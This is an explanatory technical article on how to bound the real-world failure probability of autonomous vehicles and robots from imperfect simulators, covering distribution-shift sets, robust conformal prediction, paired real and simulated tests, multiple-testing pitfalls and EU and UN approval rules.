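If two simulators give different values for the same quantity, however, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. When Borg and colleagues repeated the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian changed by 5 m or more in 59 of them. In each of those 59, at least one simulator was therefore off by at least 2.5 m, whatever the distance would have been with a real car.

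## Guarantees when the real distribution differs from the simulated one

Varying a simulator's parameters, or running several simulators, covers only the errors an engineer has thought of. Another approach assumes a bound on the size of the error without specifying its cause. It treats the simulator as a probability distribution over runs and assumes that the real system's distribution lies in an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a stated distance of the simulated one. The guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set.

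### Which errors an ambiguity set admits

The total variation distance τ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Failure is one such event, so the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus τ. If the simulated failure probability is 1% and τ is 0.05, the real one is at most 6%. Without more information, no smaller bound is possible, because moving 5% of the probability from passing runs to failing runs gives a distribution that is still within τ of the simulated one.

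Total variation does not depend on how much a real run differs from a simulated one. Suppose the braking car's simulator is correct except that one real run in twenty is on a wet road. Then τ is at most 0.05, however badly the car brakes in the wet. But if the real brakes always deliver 8.1 m/s² instead of the simulated 8, no real run exactly matches a simulated one, so τ is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the real car is slightly safer.

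The Wasserstein distance handles small, constant errors better. It is the smallest average distance that runs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For brakes of 8.1 m/s², it is at most 0.31 m. For the wet road, in the hardest configuration, 5% of runs move by 8.33 m, so the distance is 0.417 m. Every simulated run in that configuration has a margin of 5 m, so a real run can fail only if it moves by more than 5 m. With an average of 0.417 m, at most 0.417/5, or 8.3%, of runs can move that far, so the failure probability is at most 8.3%. The true probability is 5%.

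An f-divergence measures how much the real distribution differs from the simulated one. It is the average of f(z) over the simulated runs, where z is a run's real probability divided by its simulated probability and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the simulated failure probability is 1% and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.05, the real failure probability is at most about 5.5%.

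This definition allows runs that are rare in the simulator to be more common in the real system, but it does not allow runs that the simulator cannot produce. If the simulator cannot produce a failure, a Kullback–Leibler set of any size therefore excludes failures of the real system, purely by assumption. For example, if the simulator has no potholes, the set excludes crashes caused by potholes.

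*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a set of distributions that allows both kinds of error. Every run may move by up to ε, and a share λ of the runs may move anywhere. The whole-run gap in the transfer theorem has the same form, but an engineer measures that gap on particular pairs of runs, while this set uses the most favourable pairing. The difference matters for random systems. In the earlier example of a perfect simulator whose outputs vary between 0 and 1, independent pairs gave a gap of 0.78, even though the distance between the two distributions is zero.

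### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the scores of past runs to bound the score of a new one. The engineer scores each run so that worse runs score higher, for example by flipping the sign of the robustness value. She then uses the scores of K simulated runs, called calibration runs, to find a number C that the score of a new run will probably not exceed.

The proof ranks the new run's score among the K calibration scores. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the K others and is independent of them, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places. The probability that it is among the p lowest is therefore p/(K + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, the engineer rounds (K + 1)(1 − δ) up to a whole number p and uses the p-th lowest calibration score as C. With 1,000 calibration runs and δ = 10%, C is the 901st lowest score. According to the survey *Formal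 Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, if the scores vary continuously, the probability that the bound holds exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(K + 1), so the bound is only slightly conservative.

The probability 1 − δ is an average over the calibration runs as well as the new one. After 299 tests without a failure, conformal prediction gives a failure probability of at most 1/300 for the next test, while the zero-failure rule gives at most 1% with 95% confidence. Both are correct, but the 1/300 is an average over all possible sets of tests, whereas the 1% bound holds for at least 95% of such sets. An engineer certifying a vehicle from a single set of tests will usually need a bound with a separate confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists such bounds for several ambiguity sets.

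### Raising the quantile

If the new run comes from the real system, its chance of exceeding C can be up to τ higher than a simulated run's. Robust conformal prediction compensates by using a higher calibration score. For total variation, p becomes (K + 1)(1 − δ + τ), rounded up. With 1,000 runs, δ = 10% and τ = 0.05, the engineer uses the 951st score instead of the 901st.

For the simulated braking car, with configurations drawn uniformly from D, about 90% of runs have a margin above 15.7 m and 95% have one above 12.6 m. With λ = 0.05, the robust bound for 90% of real runs is therefore about 12.6 m. If every margin could also be wrong by up to 0.31 m, the combined set with ε = 0.31 lowers the bound to about 12.3 m. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this two-part correction to plan safe paths.

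The method needs at least (1 − δ + τ)/(δ − τ) calibration runs, a number that grows rapidly as τ approaches δ. With δ = 10%, it is 19 for τ = 0.05 and 99 for τ = 0.09. At τ = 0.1, p is 1,001 but there are only 1,000 scores, so the bound is infinite. More simulation can't make it finite, because the shift alone could account for the full 10% of real runs that the guarantee allows to exceed the bound. A guarantee for 99% of real runs is possible only if τ is below 0.01.

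### Experiments with a chosen shift

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, used the robust quantile to compute a flowpipe, a set meant to contain an entire real run with a stated probability. If the flowpipe contains no unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability. The method has three steps:

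- train a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state, and compute a set that contains all its predictions;
- score each calibration run by its largest prediction error over all state variables and time steps, after scaling the errors to comparable sizes;
- widen the set by the robust quantile of these scores.

Since the score is the largest error in the whole run, one quantile covers every time step. An earlier method bounded each error separately and added up the probabilities that the bounds fail. For a drone with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, that method would have needed 24 million calibration data points for a 99.99% guarantee, whereas Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000.

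They tested the correction for shift on a simulated quadcopter and an unstable oscillator. The "real" system was the same simulation with more noise, which they adjusted until the estimated τ was just below the assumed limit. Each test used 10,000 calibration runs. The last two columns show how many of 300,000 "real" runs stayed within the error bound.

| System | Target | Assumed τ | Estimated τ | Within bound, robust | Within bound, uncorrected |
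|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 88.58% | 70.86% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 80.50% | 49.64% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 95.87% | 55.73% |

The uncorrected bound missed its target every time. The robust bound exceeded the target by 9 to 19 percentage points, because it allows for the most harmful shift of a given size and extra noise is less harmful than that. The flowpipes are a weaker test of the correction. For the quadcopter, they contained all 10,000 test runs with or without the correction, presumably because the set of predictions was already too wide. For the oscillator, the flowpipe contained 95.91% of runs with the correction and 56.52% without it.

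*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha et al., 2023) applies the same idea while a run is in progress. Its monitor predicts the rest of the run, calculates the robustness value of that prediction and subtracts an allowance for prediction error. The allowance is the robust quantile of the error, measured as the predicted robustness value minus the actual one.

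In their first example, they took one simulated F-16 flight and added independent noise to the altitude at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated τ at 0.142 and aimed for 80% coverage, meaning the bound should hold in 80% of test runs. With 2,000 calibration runs, the robust version uses the 1,885th lowest score instead of the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions with 100 test runs each, only the robust version reached the target.

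In their main experiment, a robot arm in Nvidia's Isaac simulator had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. For the test runs, they moved the box's starting region 1 cm further along both horizontal axes. The estimated shift was 0.051 for the basic monitor and 0.076 for two versions that also show which part of the requirement is at risk. Each of the 50 repetitions used 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs. Both more detailed versions exceeded the 80% target. However, Zhao and colleagues kept only runs in which the arm placed the box successfully, so the results exclude failed grasps.

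*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to simulated drone swarms. The swarm's reference speed was 6 in calibration and 5.9 in testing, a change of less than 2%. For a requirement on a single drone, the estimated distribution shift was 0.172, equivalent to 17.2 of the 20 percentage points of error that the 80% coverage target allows. For a requirement that also covered communication, the estimated shift was 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 in swarms of five, seven and ten drones. With 500 calibration runs and 50 repetitions, the robust monitor's coverage for the single drone was centred above the target, while the uncorrected monitor's coverage fell short for the swarm of five.

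All these experiments used another simulation as the "real" system. They confirm that the correction works when τ is known, but they don't show that anyone can find τ for a physical vehicle.

### Where the number τ comes from

Hashemi and colleagues estimated τ by comparing 300,000 runs from each system. If a physical drone completed 300,000 flights without a failure, the zero-failure rule would bound its failure probability at about 0.001% with 95% confidence. A simulator would then be unnecessary for supporting a guarantee of 80%. The circularity objection therefore also applies to a measured simulator gap.

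Testers can compare only the robustness values, or whatever scores the guarantee uses, instead of whole runs. By the data-processing inequality, the distance τ between two distributions can't grow when both sets of runs are reduced to scores in the same way, and it often shrinks a lot. For the car with brakes of 8.1 m/s², τ is 1 for whole runs but only about 0.008 for the final margins. In the F-16 example, the independent noise at more than 100 time steps puts τ for whole runs above 0.7, which would have made the 80% guarantee empty. Zhao and colleagues used the distance between the scores, which is 0.142.

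A smaller τ is still hard to certify. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that no useful upper confidence bound on total variation exists without assumptions about the distributions, even for distributions of a single number and however large the samples. This is because very different distributions can produce samples that look alike. For example, if one distribution is continuous and the other is spread over a trillion separate points, the total variation distance between them is 1, but no sample of practical size would reveal it.

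*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) shows how to compute lower bounds on that distance from data. The oscillator results in the table give a rough one. The uncorrected bound should have held in 77% of runs but held in 55.73%, so τ is probably at least about 0.213. That is slightly above the estimate of 0.2085, although random variation in the calibration runs could explain the difference. Data can therefore show that an assumed τ is too small, but not that it is large enough. Zhao and colleagues estimated their shifts for the robot arm by fitting smooth curves to 800 scores from each distribution, which assumes that the true distributions are also smooth.

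Bounding a score doesn't require the probabilities of all events, so an engineer can avoid the impossibility result by comparing only the share of runs below each robustness value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all these shares at once. With 300 real runs and 95% confidence, every observed share is within 0.078 of the true one.

But this is circular, because the engineer can already conclude from the 300 runs that the real failure probability is at most the observed share of failures plus 0.078. The bound obtained through the simulator is the simulated share of failures, plus the largest difference between the simulated and observed shares, plus the same 0.078, so it can never be lower than the direct bound. If none of the 300 runs fails, the zero-failure rule gives 1%, which is lower than either bound.

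Comparing only passes and failures doesn't make τ easier to find. The total variation distance is then the difference between the real and simulated failure probabilities, so finding τ amounts to finding the real failure probability.

One estimate of the shift can also serve several requirements, which reduces the work per requirement, if each requirement depends only on the quantity that the engineer compared. For example, a shift measured on the car's final gap to the obstacle applies to a requirement that the gap exceed 2 m, but not to a limit of 8.05 m/s² on deceleration for passenger comfort. The simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and always meets that limit, while the real car brakes at 8.1 m/s² and always exceeds it, even though their final gaps have almost the same distribution.

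A τ for whole runs would cover every requirement, but it is usually close to 1 and impossible to certify from samples. An estimate made for one controller can't be reused for another without further argument, because the new controller produces different runs. Even where reuse is valid, the engineer usually doesn't need it, because if she kept the recordings of the real runs, she can score them directly against the new requirement.

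The objection does not apply when τ comes from something other than tests of the vehicle. If weather records show that at most 5% of trips are on wet roads, and the simulator is accurate on dry ones, τ is at most 0.05. τ can also be bounded without test runs in the robot-arm experiment, because only the distribution of starting positions changed. Those positions fill a square 20 cm wide, and moving it by 1 cm along both axes leaves an overlap of 90.25%. Before the failed grasps are removed, τ is therefore at most 0.0975 for whole runs and every requirement. This bound is larger than the estimates of 0.051 and 0.076, but it is small enough for an 80% guarantee.

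An engineer can also leave τ unspecified and report the largest shift the guarantee tolerates. Zhao and colleagues recommend something close to this in the 2025 paper. They say the shift is often not known exactly, and they treat it as a parameter for making the monitor more robust. Reporting the tolerated shift helps engineers compare two designs, but it gives no failure probability for the real vehicle until someone justifies a value of τ.

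### Correcting the simulator with paired tests

If real tests are unavoidable, a simulator may still reduce the number needed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, which uses a few real tests to correct the average of many simulated ones. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. The engineer first chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each test, then proceeds as follows:

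- draw n + N test situations from the distribution of interest and build a simulated copy of each;
- run the robot's controller in every copy, giving simulated scores f;
- pick n of the situations at random and run the real robot in them, giving real scores Y;
- average the difference Y − f over these n pairs;
- add this average difference to the average of all n + N simulated scores.

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real robot scores 0.10 less than its simulated copy on average, the estimate for the real robot is 0.70. This estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the paired tests measure the simulator's average error. SureSim then computes a confidence interval using a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid for any number of tests and requires only known limits on the scores. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that raw simulated success rates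 can't provide such an interval for the real robot.

The interval narrows only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally variable and have correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of a real score. The correlation must then be above 0.5 for the simulator to narrow the interval, even with unlimited simulation.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from a photograph of each, and used objects from an existing library for the additional simulations. They tested their first controller, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, on other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired real and simulated tests and 700 further simulations, the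 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real tests alone. Since the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tests, matching it with real tests alone would have taken about 82, which agrees with the reported reduction of over 25% in real tests.

For π0, a general-purpose robot model trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. Without one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim did no better than real tests alone. An engineer can't know the correlation, or predict the saving, until they have used part of the hardware budget to run some pairs.

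The theorem requires all the situations to come from the same distribution, which the experiment didn't ensure. The 60 paired objects came from the real collection and the 700 others from the library, although Badithela and colleagues removed library objects that had no counterpart among the real ones. If the library objects were easier and scored 0.1 higher in simulation, the estimate would be about 0.09 too high. The pairs couldn't correct this, because they measure only the simulator's error on the real collection.

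SureSim bounds the average score, not the worst case. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average determines the failure probability over the chosen distribution. With partial credit, the average no longer determines that probability. For example, an average of 0.5 could mean that the robot grasps every object but never completes the task.

Paired tests also help least when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most for certification. If 60 pairs contain no false pass (a simulated success paired with a real failure), the real failure probability is at most 4.9% plus the simulated failure probability, at 95% confidence. But if all 60 real tests succeed, the bound from those tests alone is 4.9%.

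The simulator is more useful when failures are common and it predicts them well. Suppose 6 of the 60 real tests fail, the same 6 fail in simulation, and a very large number of simulations puts the simulated failure probability at 10%. The real tests alone give an upper bound of 18.8% on the real failure probability, while using the pairs of real and simulated results lowers that bound to 14.9%.

### Methods that followed SureSim

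Building a matching simulation for each real test takes a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) keeps SureSim's paired design but creates the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs.

In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) don't need pairs. They train a neural network to predict the real score from a description of the situation, using any available data, such as data from simulations, earlier versions of the controller or tests in another country. They average the network's predictions over many new situations in which nobody has run the system, then add its average error on real tests kept out of its training. The estimate is unbiased even if the training data is unrepresentative, provided the new situations and the real tests both come from the distribution in which the system will operate.

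One experiment estimated the average error of a driving system's planned path in Germany by combining German tests with earlier results from the United States. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20% compared with using the German tests alone. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from combining 200 tests of a new driving system with 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions. The resulting estimate was about as precise as one from 325 tests of the new system alone. However, the driving scores treated as real came from a simulator. In a hardware experiment, a robot arm stacked cubes in 100 real trials, and adding 5,000 simulated trials of a different controller consistently reduced the variance.

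X4Val's confidence intervals carry a weaker guarantee than SureSim's because they rely on a normal approximation, which is reliable only with enough varied results. If all 100 real trials succeed and the network always predicts success, the formula gives a success rate of 100% with an interval of zero width, while the zero-failure rule still allows a failure probability of up to 3%.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much weight each real test gets. Before each test, the algorithm bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and tests with larger bets count for more. The simulators don't have to resemble reality closely, as long as they help predict which side of the estimate a result will fall on. But unequal weights can bias the estimate. The paper proves that the method beats a plain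 average only if the reduction in variance is larger than the square of this bias.

All of these methods estimate an average. Luo and colleagues leave quantiles and measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

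## What stays outside the bounds

Every bound described so far applies only to the configurations in D, one written requirement and one version of the vehicle. Even if the mathematics is correct and the premises are true, the vehicle can still hurt someone in a way the bound does not cover.

### Situations missing from D

A configuration of the braking car consists of a speed and a distance. No search over those two numbers can find a crash with a cyclist, because no value of d puts a cyclist on the road. Random tests from D have the same limitation. The engineer can add the cyclist's position and speed, but only if someone has thought of the cyclist, and the extra inputs make the search require more computation.

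An engineer can estimate how much situations outside D matter if she knows how often the vehicle meets them. Suppose the failure probability within D is at most 0.1%, but 1% of real trips involve situations outside D. The car might fail on all of those trips, so its overall failure probability could be as high as 1.1%. More testing within D can't bring that bound below 1%. To lower it, she has to extend D and then check records of real trips. If 2,995 randomly chosen trips all lie within the new D, she can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of trips fall outside it.

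The set D can be narrow in industrial practice. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that ANYbotics uses to test its four-legged inspection robots. Engineers build a test by hand, such as a narrow corridor or a doorway. The search then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles, or shifts the robot's starting point, to bring the robot closer to a collision. The obstacles don't move during a run, so a worker who steps into the robot's path is outside D.

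Road works, for example, are hard to reduce to a few numbers because the cones, signs, machines and workers are arranged differently at every site. In November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone on 5 November. It also said a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. In ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), a DMV spokesperson calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused commercial freeway rides in all its markets.

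Cars with a good average safety record can still have such a problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure averages over all kinds of driving, so it can't show how the cars behave at a freeway closure.

A bound over D is more useful if the vehicle can recognise when it is leaving D. The EU's regulation on automated driving, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires something similar. The manufacturer declares an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system may drive, such as certain weather, light and road types. The car must detect the limits of this domain and come to a safe stop when it reaches them.

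The guarantee then depends on the detector as well. If 1% of trips leave D and the detector misses 5% of those departures, the car continues without a guarantee on 0.05% of trips. Tests within D can't measure how often the detector misses a departure. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) presents a monitor for drones that learns what normal control signals look like and warns of unusual ones. In detecting uncertain decisions, it reached a precision (the share of warnings that are correct) of up to 96%, but precision doesn't count the cases that a monitor misses. In the same work, unusual navigation patterns preceded at most 89% of unsafe states, so at least 11% came without that warning sign.

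### Runs that meet the requirement and are still dangerous

If the requirement is that the car never hits anything, a run in which it drives through a construction zone and happens to miss everyone would have a positive robustness value, and the search would count it as a pass. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving a hazard even though the company reported no collisions.

The braking car has the same problem if it carries standing passengers. In its hardest configuration, the simulated car stops with 5 m to spare, but it brakes at 8 m/s², hard enough to throw people to the floor. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the EU regulation normally limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², although it allows more in an emergency. At 2.4 m/s², the car would need 93 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the longest distance in D is 60 m. To stop before an obstacle 40 m away without exceeding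 2.4 m/s², the car would have to approach at no more than 12.7 m/s. A search that measures only the gap to the obstacle would not detect this conflict.

A car can also keep its distance from obstacles by braking hard for things that aren't obstacles. If it makes an emergency stop for a manhole cover, that distance stays positive, but the driver behind may run into the car. The EU regulation therefore has a separate test in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over.

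If the engineer joins several requirements with "and", she has to decide how many metres of distance are worth one m/s² of braking, because the margins have different units. Her choice affects which kind of failure the search targets. Some requirements are hard to write as a formula at all. For example, the EU tests must also confirm that the car shows "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour" in situations such as merging into dense traffic.

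The search objective can also cover only part of the requirement. At ANYbotics, a mission succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time without a collision, but the search minimises only the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle. The developers consider this a good proxy because collisions become more likely as the robot gets closer to obstacles. But a mission also fails if the robot stops in the middle of an empty room and runs out of time. The objective doesn't guide the search towards such failures, because the robot is far from every obstacle.

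### Testing one controller after another

A check with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a controller that is worse than claimed. If an engineer independently checks ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If she tests all ten on the same random configurations, the checks are no longer independent, and the chance can be as high as 50%.

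Repeatedly repairing and retesting one controller creates the same risk. Suppose its true failure probability is 1% and none of the repairs has any effect. It will pass 299 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so a team that runs 299 fresh tests on each attempt will need about 20 attempts on average to get a pass.

One remedy is to use separate tests for choosing a controller and certifying it. The engineer can pick the best of the ten controllers using any tests she likes, then test only that one on 299 fresh configurations. If it passes them all, she can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%. The 2022 study that tried at least ten sets of controllers did this with its 20,000 further simulated runs. If the chosen controller fails the final check, the engineer can't simply repeat the check on the next one and claim the same confidence, because she would have had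 two chances to pass.

The other remedy is to divide the error budget. If each of the ten checks has at most a 0.5% chance of a false pass, the chance of any false pass is at most 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. Each controller then needs 528 clean tests instead of 299. The increase is less than double because the number of tests grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

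A team that doesn't know how many versions it will test can give version k an error probability of 5%/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most 5%, however many versions it tests. The first version needs 368 clean tests and the tenth needs 766.

Reusing tests that a search generated against one algorithm can bias a comparison with another. In the pilot study at ANYbotics, the search generated tests against an experimental navigation algorithm, which completed 40.3% of the missions. A newer algorithm completed 71.2% of the same missions, and Khatiri and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. But the search had chosen those tests because they were difficult for the first algorithm. If two algorithms each fail in 1% of D, with no overlap, the first scores 0% and the second 100% on a test set made up of the first one's failures.

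A fair comparison of algorithms requires random tests, or a set of tests built against each algorithm with the same effort. Khatiri and colleagues also built a set against the newer algorithm. But after the pilot, ANYbotics generated three sets of tests for its current release and reused them to compare four candidates for the next one. This shows whether a candidate still has the old weaknesses, but it is a poor way to find new ones.

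MazraehKhatiri reports that ANYbotics has since made the tests compulsory before each release. A later version of the system cut the time for a set of tests from hours to minutes, so engineers can compare many new machine-learning models. Faster testing makes the error budget more important. If a team used independent 95% checks on 100 models that were all slightly too unsafe, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 99.4%.

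### After an update

A software update can change the simulator gap even if the hardware stays the same. In the earlier braking example, the car's real brakes deliver seven eighths of the commanded deceleration. Suppose an update makes the car brake earlier and more gently, at a commanded 4 m/s² instead of 8. From 20 m/s, the simulated car now needs 50 m to brake to a stop and the real one needs 57.14 m, so the whole-run gap doubles from 3.57 to 7.14 m. If the engineer subtracts the old gap from the new simulated margin, she overestimates the real margin by 3.57 m.

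The gap function is still correct because it doesn't depend on the controller. What the engineer has to remeasure therefore depends on what changed and how she defined the gap.

| Change | Worst case in the simulator | One-step gap | Whole-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller software | Search again | Still valid if it covers the new states and commands | Measure again |
| Sensor | Search again with a model of the new sensor | Still valid for the vehicle's motion; measure the sensor's error | Measure again |
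| Brakes, tyres or load | Still valid if the simulator stays the same | Measure again | Measure again |
| Simulator | Search again | Measure again | Measure again |

Norm bounds and slope limits on the robustness value must also be justified again after a software update, because the new controller may switch between braking and swerving at a different point.

Sometimes the engineer can keep the old evidence by showing that the update changes very little. She feeds the sensor recordings from randomly chosen real runs into the new software and compares its commands with the recorded ones. If the software is deterministic and every command in a run is identical, the new version would have driven that run the same way. If 598 runs show no difference, she can claim with 95% confidence that the update affects fewer than 0.5% of such runs, and therefore raises the failure probability by at most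 0.5 percentage points. This method doesn't help with an update that is meant to change how the car drives.

Even real driving records lose some of their value after an update. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the miles already driven. The EU regulation requires the car to store the software version with each event it records, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, so part of this evidence can be sorted by version.

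A correction also needs separate evidence that it works. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions followed similar incidents on 18 May, before the November incidents occurred. The DMV said its new restriction would stay in place until Waymo demonstrated effective corrections.

Vehicles also change without an update, as parts wear out. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to manage wear, especially of sensors, over the vehicle's lifetime. Measuring the gap therefore means repeating some of the paired runs on old vehicles as well as new ones.

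### What authorities require of simulated evidence

The EU regulation accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approval, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on tracks and public roads, including tests with road works marked by signs and cones, as far as these fall within the car's operational design domain.

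Many of the safety requirements are worst-case claims over a set of configurations. For example, a car travelling at any speed up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A few witnessed tests can't establish this for every combination of speed, position and light. The manufacturer has to convince the authority that the car is safely controlled in untested conditions. The rules on tests don't specify what should justify extending the results to those conditions, such as a limit on how fast the margin can change as conditions vary.

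The regulation has a separate part on the credibility of simulators. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

- justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results;
- find out which parameters affect the results most, by varying them;
- state the variance of any random model, and be able to repeat its runs exactly;
- store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and trace the data to that version.

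These are sensible demands, and the last would let an engineer see which results a simulator update has made obsolete. But the tolerance requirement contains no number and doesn't say that the tolerance must bound the largest error. A manufacturer might therefore offer a correlation, which can be high even if the simulator overestimates every success rate.

Another clause requires the scenarios used to validate the simulator to be enough to show that it will perform the same way outside the validated range. No number of paired tests inside that range can show this without an assumption about how the gap between the simulator and reality changes outside it.

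A footnote in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures. Neither the performance requirements nor the list of track and road tests sets a confidence level or a number of repetitions. By the zero-failure rule, showing a fatality rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a fatality.

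For most uses, the EU limits registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 a year. A fleet of that size, driving day and night, would need about 2.3 years to complete those hours, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting the limit for automated valet parking but leaves the rules on simulator credibility unchanged.

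The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted its own rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet in force in early December. Parties to the underlying treaty have six months from 30 July to object to the new Regulation No. 185, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

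Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). The rules also require a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and monitoring of vehicles on the road. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules says they rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of a parallel UN regulation by the law firm Sidley, also describes an approach based on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. On these accounts, a manufacturer could use a statistical bound to support its safety case, but the rules do not focus on reaching a fixed number.

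Coverage may become more important than such a bound. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes Regulation No. 185 as the first to require proof that the tests cover the operational design domain, with documented metrics and targets. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in this reading. A coverage target would make it harder to leave out road works or rain. But a manufacturer could divide speed and distance into cells, run one test in each and report full coverage. For the braking car, this grid bounds the worst case only because we know how fast the margin can change between tests.
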